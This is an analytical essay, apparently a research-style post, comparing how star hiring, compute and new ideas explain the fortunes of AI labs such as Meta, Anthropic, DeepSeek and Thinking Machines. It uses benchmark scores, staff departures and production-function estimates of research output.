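Neither company is known to have made offers as large as those reported for Meta. Moonshot AI had also overtaken Meta in July, when its Kimi K3 scored 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). On these figures, Meta was improving slightly faster than labs in a similar position, but the difference is too small to attribute to any one cause.

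The comparison has serious weaknesses. It begins in July, a year after most of the hiring, so it misses the recovery from Llama 4, when the recruits probably mattered most. SpaceXAI has enormous compute of its own. Z.ai may look closer to Meta than it is. GLM-5.3 scored only 32 on the October version of the index, 12 points below Muse Wonder, though Muse Wonder is newer. A better comparison would track several struggling labs from spring 2025 on one fixed set of private tests, but no such series covers them all.

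The recruits probably sped up the recovery by some months, mainly by bringing methods that Meta's existing staff had not mastered. That could have been worth the money. If Meta valued each month sooner it reached the frontier at even $1 billion, saving two months would pay for the 50 hypothetical stars for more than a year.

### Who left

The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) reports that Avi Verma and Ethan Knight each returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta. Rishabh Agarwal, who had joined Meta in April 2025, announced he was leaving the same week. Meta said that only Knight had belonged to TBD Lab.

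Meta may also have come close to losing Shengjia Zhao, one of the original developers of ChatGPT. According to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder, he threatened to return to OpenAI and signed the paperwork to do so, and Meta then gave him the title of chief AI scientist. A Meta spokesman replied that Zhao had been a co-founder of the lab and one of its leaders from the start, which could be true even if he had threatened to leave.

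Jiahui Yu, another recruit from OpenAI, left in August 2026, and Andrew Tulloch followed in September after about 11 months. Tulloch drew the largest reported offer of the campaign, though he may not have been the most expensive hire. 杨 (2026), in *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had offered him a package worth up to $1.5 billion if he earned the highest bonuses and the shares did very well. Meta disputed the figure. Tulloch turned the offer down, then joined a few months later on undisclosed terms. If his stock vested evenly over four years, he would have received less than a quarter of it by the time he left.

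Andrew Tulloch's return to Meta should have been easy, since he had worked there for 11 years before he went to OpenAI in 2023. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he delayed leaving until Meta launched the Muse agent. His reason for leaving is unclear, and Meta declined to comment.

In July, Kan and colleagues had listed Meta letting its top researchers go as one of the events that would make them much less confident in the company. Muse Wonder still came out on schedule a month after Tulloch left, but Meta had probably finished most of the work on it by then. Any damage would appear in Meta's 2027 models.

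Meta can also replace people quickly. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz joined Superintelligence Labs in August. He had co-founded Thinking Machines with Tulloch and others and had returned to OpenAI earlier that year. In April Meta hired three people from OpenAI's compute team, but by July one had quit over the culture of Meta's infrastructure group. Pay can keep a lab staffed, but each newcomer needs time to learn its systems.

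### Catch-up without a visible breakthrough

Meta's spending mostly worked as an attempt to catch up. Llama 4 was far behind the best models, but by September 2026 Meta was within about two months of OpenAI on a broad set of tests. The October version of the index suggests that Meta was further behind on difficult coding and science than earlier scores implied, and no Meta model has led the overall index. Still, Meta now has a competitive model for its own products, which is much of what Zuckerberg wanted.

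Meta has also improved its models steadily. It released four versions of Muse Spark in five months, and each of the last two scored about four points more than the one before on the scale in use in September. Its cheaper models are good value. Muse Ember scores 36, the same as Claude Haiku 5.5, but costs $0.14 per task instead of $0.41. Part of the saving comes from a lower price for text the model has already processed, but Muse Ember is also more efficient, needing only about a third as many words of output.

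A breakthrough is harder to find. Muse Spark has a mode in which several copies of the model work on parts of a problem in parallel, but Meta itself compared this mode with existing products from Google and OpenAI. For Muse Wonder, Meta advertises "Active Memory", the ability to keep track of what matters to a user across conversations, and "Active Focus", the ability to persist with a hard task by trying other approaches. Both names refer to abilities rather than training methods. Nothing that Superintelligence Labs has published about the Muse models is known to have become a standard method elsewhere.

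This is weaker evidence than it would have been for Llama. Meta published the Llama models for others to download and study, but it has kept its most capable Muse models closed, so an important idea could stay inside the company for a while. Fourteen months is also a short time to have a new idea, test it at scale and persuade other labs to adopt it.

But if Meta had a secret method that made its best models far more efficient, their prices would probably show some sign of it. Muse Wonder costs $6.95 per task on the index and scores 44, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1.27 and scores 55. Prices also reflect profit margins and business strategy, but Zuckerberg has promised aggressive pricing, so Meta has little reason to hide such an advantage by charging more.

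## How other labs with and without expensive stars have fared

Meta added stars, chips, data and new managers all at once, so no one can tell from its recovery which mattered most. Other labs had only some of these. Thinking Machines had famous founders but far fewer chips than Meta. DeepSeek had limited chips and hardly any famous names. Microsoft and Amazon had enormous computing resources and hired whole teams from start-ups, but neither has built a leading model.

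### Famous founders with less compute

Mira Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with a group of OpenAI veterans, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Five months later it raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. According to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026), this was the largest seed round in Silicon Valley's history.

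Then most of the founding group left. By April 2026, Meta had hired five of them, three had returned to OpenAI and one had joined xAI, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). Another co-founder, Lilian Weng, resigned in July, saying she was physically and mentally exhausted. Two days later she was reported to be joining OpenAI to lead research on AI systems that improve themselves, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). Only about a third of the wider team left, according to Стаценко, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

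A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the January departures were mostly about money. A young lab can offer its founders shares that might one day be worth billions, but it can't pay many people millions in cash, and stock in Google or Meta is safer. Young labs may also struggle to get enough chips, because Nvidia gives priority to bigger customers. Some staff had been frustrated that the start-up had no clear product plan. The researcher suspected OpenAI of timing its hires to damage the start-up's fundraising, since investors dislike seeing founders leave.

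Thinking Machines had released only Tinker, a service for adapting existing models, when those founders left. It released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) states that the model was not the strongest available, open or closed, and recommends it as a base for customers to adapt. Inkling scored 41 on the Intelligence Index that month, while the leading model scored 60.

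The company improved quickly after that. *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (孙, 2026) reports that Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scores 31 on the harder version of the index introduced in October, compared with 13 for its predecessor. The new model also has about twice as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so better methods account for only part of the gain. In one of the company's own tests, Inkling 2 Small spent 4 hours 17 minutes and $426 adapting a small Chinese model, and cut that model's prediction error by about 15%.

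A score of 31 is 27 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, but it is too early to call Thinking Machines a failure. The company released Inkling after 17 months, while Anthropic took about two years to release its first public model and three to match GPT-4.

There is little sign yet that Thinking Machines' famous researchers have found an alternative to the usual way of building a good model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that, in the last phase of training, Inkling learned partly from the outputs of existing open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The company's most unusual release is Inkling 2 Mini, a looped Transformer, which passes text through the same layers several times instead of adding more layers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found it unusually capable for the number of parameters it uses at a time. Google researchers had proposed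 a version of the idea in 2018, so the company's contribution was mainly to make it work.

Investors seem untroubled by the departures. In November 2026 Thinking Machines Lab was negotiating a $5 billion investment at a $40 billion valuation. That was more than three times its seed-round valuation, though below the $50 billion it had discussed a year earlier. Nvidia might supply about half the money, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. Nvidia also sells the chips that such a company needs, so its willingness to invest is weaker evidence of quality than an ordinary investor's would be.

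### Bets on a breakthrough

Thinking Machines sells products and releases models that outsiders can test. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, is more of a bet on one person's insight. Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 paper that convinced much of the field to take neural networks seriously. He now argues that making models bigger will no longer bring the leaps it once did. He thinks current models generalise far worse than people do, and that fixing this takes new research.

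SSI has raised $7 billion and employs just over 50 people, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). That is about $140 million per employee. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reports that SSI published no research in its first two years. In July 2026, Nvidia made an investment that SSI said would multiply its compute by ten within a year. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company said its research was now "worth scaling". Sutskever's co-founder Daniel Levy wrote, "Deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer."

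Even SSI, the lab that relies most on insight, needs a great deal of compute to test its ideas. One investor said its first model would appear in August, and rumours spread that the model could keep learning after its release. Current models hold new information in a temporary working memory, while this one would supposedly update its own parameters as it read. That would be a conceptual advance if it worked well. But the rumours came from investors and from people who had not named the company, and by late August SSI had released nothing that outsiders could test.

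Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, left in November 2025 after the company asked him to report to Alexandr Wang. He raised $1 billion for AMI Labs in Paris and drew its founding team almost entirely from Meta's research staff, according to The Next Web. LeCun has argued for years that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. AMI is working on world models, which learn to predict what will happen in an environment, usually by predicting its important features instead of every pixel. Its chief executive warned at the start that the work was basic research and could take years to become a product. Neither language model rankings nor the size of its first funding round can measure AMI's progress. The same is true of David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, which raised slightly more.

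Inflection shows that a respectable model may not be enough to keep such a company going. Its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who had also co-founded DeepMind, raised $1.3 billion for it in June 2023, and it was building one of the largest chip clusters in the world. In March 2024 Inflection announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with only 40% of the training compute. Less than two weeks later, Suleyman and most of the staff moved to Microsoft. Inflection had not found a way to make much money from its chatbot.

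### DeepSeek's home-trained researchers

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his staff were mostly recent graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral students on internships and people a few years into their careers, not mysterious geniuses. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on five of the company's papers. Nearly all had trained in China, and more than half had never left the country to study or work. About a quarter had some experience at an American institution.

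DeepSeek's researchers invented multi-head latent attention, which compresses the record a model keeps of earlier text so that the model needs much less memory. Liang said the idea began with one young researcher's own interest, and the company then formed a team that spent several months making it work. Moonshot AI later used the method in its Kimi models, and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm spread even more widely. Judged by what other labs have adopted, this little-known group has so far contributed more than Meta's far more expensive one.

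DeepSeek's pay was good by Chinese standards. Its job advertisements in early 2025 offered up to 1.54 million yuan a year (about $220,000) for research posts, just over half of what Meta's median research scientist earned. But an American lab couldn't necessarily hire such people at that price. Kahn and Goldman point out that Chinese labs recruit from a different pool of talent from the one OpenAI and Meta compete for. Liang still relied on very able people, but he could hire them for less.

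DeepSeek had money behind it. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export. The widely cited $5.6 million cost of training its V3 model covers only the final run, priced as if the company had rented the chips. It leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the hardware.

DeepSeek has since slipped. In August 2026 its V4 Pro scored 53, according to figures from Willison (2026), while Claude Opus 5 led with 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the October version, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the models that anyone could already download, but GLM-5.3 scored only 32, 26 points behind the overall leader. Kan and colleagues argue that Chinese labs have too little compute to reach the frontier. That is probably most of the explanation, but Moonshot AI faces the same export restrictions,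 and its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. DeepSeek has also lost several important researchers to Chinese rivals, and its staff are no longer unknown.

### Anthropic had stars before it was rich

Anthropic started with some of the best researchers in the field and did not have to outbid other labs for them. The people who left OpenAI to found it in 2021 included Dario Amodei, who had been in charge of research there; Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper; and Jared Kaplan, who had helped discover how predictably language models improve with scale. Anthropic is the usual example of a lab that won without joining the bidding, which is fair in that Amodei refused to match Meta's record offers, but misleading if it suggests that the lab succeeded without stars.

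Its ordinary pay is high too. 新智元 gives about $250,000 in salary and $125,000 in stock options a year for a junior software engineer, and $562,000 in total for a senior one. These amounts understate what employees gained, because investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. Suppose an engineer received $500,000 of shares at the first price. Eleven months later they would have been worth

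$500,000 × 380 / 61.5 ≈ $3.1 million

before allowing for the new shares that Anthropic issued in between. The company didn't have to pay that gain in cash, but its other shareholders gave up part of a very valuable business. Amodei himself has warned staff that more and more people are coming for the money, according to 新智元.

Anthropic also spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, and it has been by far the most aggressive buyer of practice tasks for programming. Kan and colleagues consider those purchases an important reason why its models are so good at coding. A strong founding team that stays together may make better use of such spending, but we can't tell from Anthropic's case how far that team would have got without it.

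### Rich companies that fell behind

Microsoft has had Suleyman's team since March 2024. It also has one of the world's largest data-centre businesses and access to OpenAI's technology. The team's first large language model, MAI-1-preview, came out in August 2025. Microsoft trained it on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and it started in 13th place on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. In October 2026, 31 months after the Inflection deal, no Microsoft model was among the top six on the Intelligence Index.

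Kan and colleagues say Microsoft squandered its early lead in coding assistants and made poor use of what it could learn from OpenAI. A more forgiving explanation is that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI prevented it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own until October 2025, and that it could sell OpenAI's models anyway. Suleyman's group therefore had less freedom and less urgency than a lab whose survival depended on its next model. The hire may have been poor value, but the slow progress isn't good evidence about the group's ability.

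Amazon is similar in some ways. David Luan, who had arrived from Adept with much of his team, left less than two years later. The company's own Nova models are mainly a cheap option for its cloud customers. Meanwhile, it invested $8 billion in Anthropic and built a huge cluster of its own chips for Anthropic to use. According to an internal document reported by Business Insider in 2025, Amazon had difficulty recruiting AI specialists because of its pay structure, its rules about where staff must work and its reputation for being behind. Refusing to bid can therefore also hurt a company, at least one that has neither Anthropic's mission nor its fast-rising shares.

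Apple made the least effort to compete. Its capital spending in the 2025 financial year was about $13 billion, a small fraction of Meta's, and it let Ruoming Pang go without a counter-offer. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini would become the basis for Apple's next foundation models. Apple may well have decided that renting a good model was cheaper than building one. Apple could have spent more but chose not to, so its case doesn't show what money can buy.

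xAI, now SpaceXAI, is the most awkward case for anyone who thinks a stable team is essential. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 with 11 other people, several of them respected researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google. By July 2025 its Grok 4 led the Intelligence Index. By the end of March 2026 all 11 had reportedly left, and Musk said he was rebuilding the company from the foundations because it had not been built properly the first time.

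SpaceXAI's results got much better after its founders left. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gives Grok 4.6 a score of 61 in August, level with OpenAI's best model at the time and two points behind Anthropic's. Grok 4.3, from earlier in the year, scores 38 on the same scale. The founders may have laid some of the groundwork, and SpaceXAI hired other people, but founders who had seemed essential in 2023 were evidently replaceable by 2026 in a company with that much compute.

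SpaceXAI also has so many chips that it rents them out. In July Kan and colleagues put its sales of computing power to Anthropic and Google at $26 billion a year. Both SpaceXAI and Amazon supply chips to a lab whose models are better than their own. A lab that knows how to use compute can rent it from companies that know less about using it.

### The cases side by side

The last column of the table uses the October version of the Intelligence Index unless it gives another date. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold the top six places in that version. Meta appears for comparison.

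| Lab | Star hiring | Compute | Stability of the team | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Star founders; no record offers; more stars joined in 2026 | Very large, mostly rented | High | First, at 58 |
| SpaceXAI | Strong founding team | Very large; rents some out | All of Musk's 11 co-founders left | Two points behind the leader in August; outside the top six in October |
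| Meta | Record offers from 2025 | Very large | Several stars left within about a year | Muse Wonder at 44 |
| DeepSeek | Few famous names; mostly trained in China | Limited by export controls | Lost several leading researchers | About 32 |
| Thinking Machines | Famous founders | Modest but growing | Lost most of its founding group | 31 |
| Safe Superintelligence | One very famous founder | Modest; plans a tenfold increase | Lost its first chief executive to Meta | No public model by late August |
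| AMI Labs | Famous founder and former Meta colleagues | Modest | Too new to judge | Not building a comparable model |
| Microsoft | Inflection's team | Very large, but much of it serves customers | Suleyman has stayed | Outside the top six |
| Amazon | Adept's team | Very large, but much of it serves customers | Adept's leader left | Outside the top six |
| Apple | Lost people to Meta | Small for its size | Lost the head of its models team | Relies on Google's Gemini |

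Compute has the clearest connection with the last column. Every lab at the very top has a vast amount. Anthropic started with far less and bought more as it grew. But Thinking Machines is far behind, and it is the only newer start-up here with famous founders, modest compute and a model that can be compared. Among labs with limited compute, Moonshot AI came nearest to the top in August, when its Kimi K3 was just behind Grok 4.6, but it has since fallen back. Microsoft and Amazon show that compute isn't enough by itself, although both were using much of theirs to serve other companies, so their total spending exaggerates what their own researchers had.

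Record pay fits the results much less well. Anthropic leads without it, Meta paid it and remains behind, and DeepSeek made useful inventions while advertising salaries well below Meta's median. The successful labs each have a core of people who know how to train a large model and have the authority to use the available chips. A lab can be founded by such people, as Anthropic was, train them, as DeepSeek did, or buy them, as Meta did. Buying them is the fastest option for a company that has fallen behind, which may be why it is also the most expensive.

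### How little ten labs can prove

Famous successes are a poor sample for judging a strategy. By mid-2023 four American start-ups, Anthropic, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, had well-known founders and valuations of at least about $1 billion. By the end of August 2024 larger companies had hired away the leaders of all but Anthropic, whose excellent team stayed together and won. The strategy therefore worked for only one of the four. DeepSeek is also a famous success whose counterparts are less well known. 01.AI, founded by the celebrated investor and former Google executive Kai-Fu Lee, stopped training the very largest models in early 2025, and Baichuan turned to medicine.

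Ten labs are also too few to separate several causes. Suppose three out of nine labs succeed, and three out of the nine share some feature. The chance that these are the same three by luck alone is 1 in 84, which sounds convincing. But there are many features to choose from and many ways to define each one. If someone tries 20 independent definitions, the chance of at least one perfect match by luck is

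1 − (83/84)²⁰ ≈ 21%

How well each lab appears to have fared also depends on when they are compared. DeepSeek would have ranked near the top in January 2025, and xAI would have counted as a failure in spring 2026.

Success also attracts stars, which makes them look more useful than they were. Andrej Karpathy and John Jumper joined Anthropic in May and June 2026, when its models were already among the best in the world. 新智元 cites a count of at least six former chief technology officers of billion-dollar start-ups who joined between late 2024 and mid-2026, including Niki Parmar, a co-author of the Transformer paper and a co-founder of Adept. By the end of 2026 Anthropic had both the leading model and an unusual number of famous researchers, but many of them had arrived too late to have caused its rise. Retention is also partly a result of success, because people have good reasons to stay at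 a company that is winning and to leave one that isn't.

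## Whether people, compute or money limit new ideas

Among the ten labs, success tracked compute more closely than famous names. But those labs were mostly competing using known methods, and a lack of new ideas could still hold all of them back. Some prominent researchers think the industry now has more chips than good ideas for using them. Others think progress depends mostly on compute, and that researchers find the ideas once they have enough of it.

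### The case that ideas are scarce

Ilya Sutskever, SSI's co-founder, argued that ideas are scarce in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. By his account, researchers tried many approaches from 2012 to 2020 to see what worked, then from about 2020 to 2025 mostly scaled up one recipe, pretraining. Companies liked this because larger training runs were a low-risk investment. But training data is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he concluded that "in some sense we are back to the age of research". He also said that scaling had led everyone to do the same thing, leaving "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

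His best evidence is that some famous ideas needed little compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition network he helped build in 2012, ran on two graphics chips. The experiments in the Transformer paper each used at most 64 chips from 2017, which he compares to about two of today's. A frontier lab could run thousands of experiments that size, so a lack of compute alone can't explain why such ideas are rare.

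Patel objected that people came to trust the Transformer because it kept working at larger scales, so a company with 50 ideas needs compute to find out which is the next Transformer. Sutskever agreed with this account of the Transformer, but said that SSI had enough compute to prove its own ideas, partly because its rivals use so much of theirs to serve customers. SSI had raised $3 billion by then. Patel pointed out that OpenAI was thought to spend $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone.

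Sutskever's emphasis has shifted. His earlier interview with Patel, given while he was still OpenAI's chief scientist, has a section headed "New ideas are overrated". In July 2026, a deal with Nvidia gave SSI access to the chipmaker's newest hardware, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). The deal is consistent with his view in the 2025 Patel interview that building the best system takes more compute than proving an idea.

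Yann LeCun thinks the missing idea is a world model, which he believes a machine needs to plan its actions. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said of large language models in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 he said that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars behind it was counting on scaling to be enough, and called this "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). That summer he said that for signals such as video and industrial sensors, "LLMs are completely useless, essentially", according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*.

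LeCun kept his position in 2026 as new evidence appeared. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. This suggests that a great deal of research can go ahead without the idea LeCun is working on, though a proof doesn't refute a complaint about the physical world. Investors have given him and Sutskever large sums because they believe the big labs lack something important, but the big labs have raised far more by promising that scaling works.

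### The case that compute comes first

The best-known statement of the opposing view is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He says that researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into programs, which helped at first and then stopped helping, and that more general methods eventually overtook these programs by using much more computation for search or learning.

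Chess is one of Sutton's examples. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode a human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning then did better with even less human knowledge. Sutton argues that this happens because computing keeps getting cheaper, so a shortcut that suits today's machines soon loses its value, often in little more time than a research project takes.

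Sutton's claim is about which kind of idea works best in the long run, though people sometimes cite the essay as if it said that ideas don't matter. Search and learning are ideas too, and somebody had to work out how to apply them to Go. Sutton also doesn't fully agree with the companies that quote him. In September 2025 he told Patel that language models were the wrong starting point, because they learn by imitating people instead of from their own experience.

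Andrej Karpathy gave a more practical version of the scaling view in a 2024 comment that Willison preserved. Around 2011, he wasn't sure what he would have done with a computer ten times as big, but after GPT-3 he would "know exactly what to do with it". He thought better algorithms had become a bonus, though possibly not forever.

Patel moved towards this side in 2026. Early in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030. Part of his reasoning is that AI research rewards persistence and combining known ideas more than deep theory. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier because many researchers had already recognised that attention was useful. On this view, the field was held back by a shortage of people and compute to try the combinations rather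 than by a shortage of genius.

Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is. Anyone who knows the answer can pick out the right pieces from the papers of 2015, but a researcher at the time would also have seen many that led nowhere. Douglas hasn't finished the essay that would set out the steps. Still, if he is even roughly right, the most important idea of the past decade was about two years late, and more attempts might have produced it sooner.

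### A formula for research output

Economists study such questions with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mixture of inputs produces. A common one for research is

F = (½ × C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

C is the compute available for research, L is research labour and F is the resulting effective research effort. The two factors of one half give the inputs equal weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case having plenty of one is little use without the other.

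Suppose a lab starts with C = 1 and L = 1, so that F = 1, and then increases its research labour tenfold without buying any chips. If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and

F = 1 / (½ + ½ × 1/10) = 1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8

If σ is 2, the exponent is ½, and

F = (½ + ½ × √10)² ≈ 4.3

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | 10 times the labour and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
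| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 10 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, hiring alone can at most double the lab's output. The formula treats the inputs alike, so a company that increases its chips tenfold without hiring anyone gets the same figures. Progress may also rise more slowly than effort, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If progress grows only with the square root of effort, the 4.3 falls to 2.1 and the 1.8 to 1.3.

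Better research taste has a different effect from more staff. Suppose a lab's chips allow 100 experiments a month, two of which lead to a useful improvement. If the lab hires ten times as many people, they still have to share about 100 experiments. But if its researchers choose better, four of the 100 might succeed. In the formula, doubling the yield of every experiment is equivalent to doubling C. With σ at 0.5, this raises the output of the lab with ten times the labour from 1.8 to

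1 / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1/10) ≈ 3.3

It also raises the most that hiring could achieve from 2 to 4, so good judgement is especially valuable when compute is scarce and staff are plentiful. This could justify a star's pay better than one more person's work could, as long as the star influences the experiments that colleagues run.

The NanoGPT speedrun contributors METR interviewed spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder. If 12 of the 16 hours behind a typical 1% gain went into failures, a researcher who could spot half of those failures in advance would need 10 hours.

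### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that if compute gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a lab will use more compute per researcher, and that this shift will be larger if the two are easy to substitute for each other. A 1% change in relative prices should change the ratio of compute to labour by σ%.

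The baseline calculation gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. With equal weights on the two, ten times the labour would raise output about 4.6 times. The alternative calculation gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

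The alternative measures compute in training runs as large as a lab's best models. Whitfill and Wu counted how many such runs a lab's research compute would allow, because its experiments may need to be nearly that large. If the price of a unit of compute halves while the largest training run becomes four times as big, an experiment at the frontier costs twice as much.

Suppose the lab spends a larger share of its research budget on compute than before. What this implies depends on how compute is measured. Raw compute has become cheaper, and buyers spend a larger share of their budget on a cheaper input when it can substitute for others. But frontier experiments have become more expensive, so spending a larger share on them suggests that the lab can't do without them.

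So the answer depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a lab can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of the size, it can do a thousand times as many, and clever design can replace a lot of compute. But the estimate of σ depends on whether useful experiments have to keep growing along with the largest models, not on a fixed ratio between their sizes.

The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Some wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The number of frontier experiments a lab could run therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the alternative estimate badly wrong.

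The baseline estimate is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as giving similar results, but when they calculated the price of compute differently, the baseline elasticity fell from 2.58, which indicates substitutes, to 0.89, which is just low enough to indicate complements. The study shows what the disagreement depends on, but it doesn't settle which side is right.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* says that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour, but doesn't include this in its model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds data and the compute for training and running models to the possible shortages, so a lab that could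 run enough experiments might still be held back by one of these.

### What labs spend on searching

Denain and Wu estimate that labs spend far more on looking for improvements than on training the final model. The pattern held across very different budgets. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, while Z.ai spent $216 million over a year and MiniMax $141 million. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025.

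These figures measure spending. Experiments make up a smaller share of the computing actually done, because chips often sit idle between experiments or while someone fixes a failed job. A company that follows others should also need less experimenting to find what works. MiniMax, where final runs took the largest share, fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model whose training compute Denain and Wu had to guess.

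Spending on this scale suggests that the labs have plenty of ideas to test. If they had run out of plausible ones, they could have saved billions of dollars by running fewer experiments. But those ideas may not include a breakthrough, and Sutskever complains that everyone has the same ones.

The spending may also explain some of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as research at roughly twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to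 help from AI.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that METR's calculation overlooks the compute used for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible lab will buy more compute to test their additional ideas. Tadepalli borrows a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour becomes twice as productive and the lab also doubles its R&D compute, progress doubles:

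2^0.55 × 2^0.45 ≈ 1.46 × 1.37 = 2

AI then gets 55% of the credit and compute 45%, so the 80% that METR attributes to AI falls to 0.80 × 0.55 = 44%. Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic expanded its R&D compute as much as this reasoning implies it should have. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Since September, Anthropic has proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that labs regularly disclose how they divide their compute. A few years of such figures from several labs would allow a much better estimate of σ.

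Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further. Lorica describes this finding as covering the next year. The finding is evidence against the view that AI labs are about to run out of ideas for steady improvement. It is less informative about breakthroughs, because most of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

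Researchers' own accounts of what limits their work are hard to interpret. A researcher who reports that compute is the bottleneck may be describing whatever caused the most recent delay. METR interviewed roughly 15 Anthropic employees and looked at staff surveys, alongside data on models, compute and staffing. In a separate review, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey about the use of AI models for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Experienced programmers in an experiment that METR published in 2025 also misjudged their own speed. They took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

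### A few big ideas that needed compute

The history of language models offers some support to both camps. Gundlach and colleagues attributed a factor of 352 to the Transformer, out of a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. Because such gains multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by logarithms:

ln 352 / ln 3,360 ≈ 72%

A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributes another 16%. Two ideas therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, and everything else contributes a factor of only 2.6. Small improvements also overlap. The gains the team measured one at a time should have multiplied to a 21.7-fold improvement, but a small model that combined them was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. A lab that pays for many small improvements may therefore get less than it expects.

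Sutskever's view would predict this concentration. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may similarly depend on finding new architectures rather than refining old ones.

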